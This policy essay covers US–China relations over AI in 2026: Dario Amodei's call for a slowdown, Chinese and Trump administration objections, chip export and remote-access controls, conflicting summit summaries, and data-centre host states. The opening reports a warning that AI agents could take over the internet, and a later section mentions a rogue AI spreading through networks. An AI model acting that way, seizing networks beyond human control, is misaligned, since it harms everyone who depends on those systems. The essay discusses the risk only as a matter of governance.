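On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He warned that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. He wanted the United States to keep its technological edge.

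*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on remote access to data centres abroad. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access. That probably made Beijing more suspicious of calls for restraint, although it doesn't show that the essay led to the rule, which The National Law Review described as long-awaited.

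Chinese state media had already rejected the essay. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *China Daily* argued that the American companies backing a slowdown wanted to "blunt China's AI advance" and keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But *China Daily* also wrote that the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

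Trump opposed a slowdown for the opposite reason, calling the efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The two objections apply to different slowdowns, so they conflict less than they seem to. China could catch up if only American companies slowed down, but the American lead would last longer if both countries slowed down while the United States kept China short of chips. Amodei's chip controls address Trump's objection but strengthen Beijing's.

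Qi cites Chinese experts who say that Americans who want to slow AI development and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. If every position on speed counts as containment, no American decision about speed could be evidence of good faith. A more useful test would be whether Washington would relax some chip controls in return for limits on AI that both sides could check. China could show good faith by saying what inspections of its own laboratories it would accept.

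### Different accounts of the same meetings

Official summaries of the 2026 summits could leave both the United States and China feeling cheated. In September the two governments used different names for their dialogue and described its purpose differently. China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting called for coordination on AI safety but did not mention American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

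Governments often publish different summaries of the same talks. Vague wording can help leaders agree on something while they keep arguing about the rest, but it also makes broken promises hard to identify. When China's commerce ministry said that the chip rule departed from the leaders' consensus, it did not name a promise that Washington had broken. Beijing could sincerely believe that the Americans had cheated while Washington sincerely believed that it had never agreed to anything about chips.

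The understandings also depend heavily on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, but he has only about two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times. Even if Beijing trusted Trump completely, it would have to judge how likely his successor was to keep his promises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

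### States without leading models or chips

Most countries develop neither the most advanced models nor the chips to run them, but a rogue AI could still spread through their networks. They would benefit from American and Chinese restraint but have little influence over it. An agreement between the two powers could also exclude them, or set limits that prevent them from ever catching up.

Countries that host data centres have more influence than those that don't. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks companies there are especially likely to pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American company could therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence when a Malaysian competitor could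 not. The Vanguard USA reported that Washington might also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These disclosures would help Washington enforce its controls, but they could also support an international register of compute. Sharing them with both Washington and Beijing, or with an international body, could help the two powers check each other's promises. If Malaysia shared them only with Washington, Beijing might see the register as part of an American effort to hold China back.

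Smaller states could hold keys to a shared switch or host a jointly run data centre. Neither superpower would then have to trust the other with sole control, but both could pressure a host that traded heavily with them. Several small states acting together might be harder to intimidate. The superpowers are also competing for partners. Trump has sought to work more closely on AI with India, Australia and Japan, according to The Straits Times, while Xi has promoted a governance framework among developing countries, according to The Korea Times.

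What is easiest for the superpowers to share may not be what other countries need most. A country with few computers gains little from research into verifying how other countries use theirs. It would gain more from access to models and computing power, but Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a possible model for an AI agreement. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many of these states have since complained that the nuclear powers did not do enough to disarm. If smaller states were asked to open their data centres to inspection under an AI agreement, they would have good reason to demand that the United States and China open theirs first.
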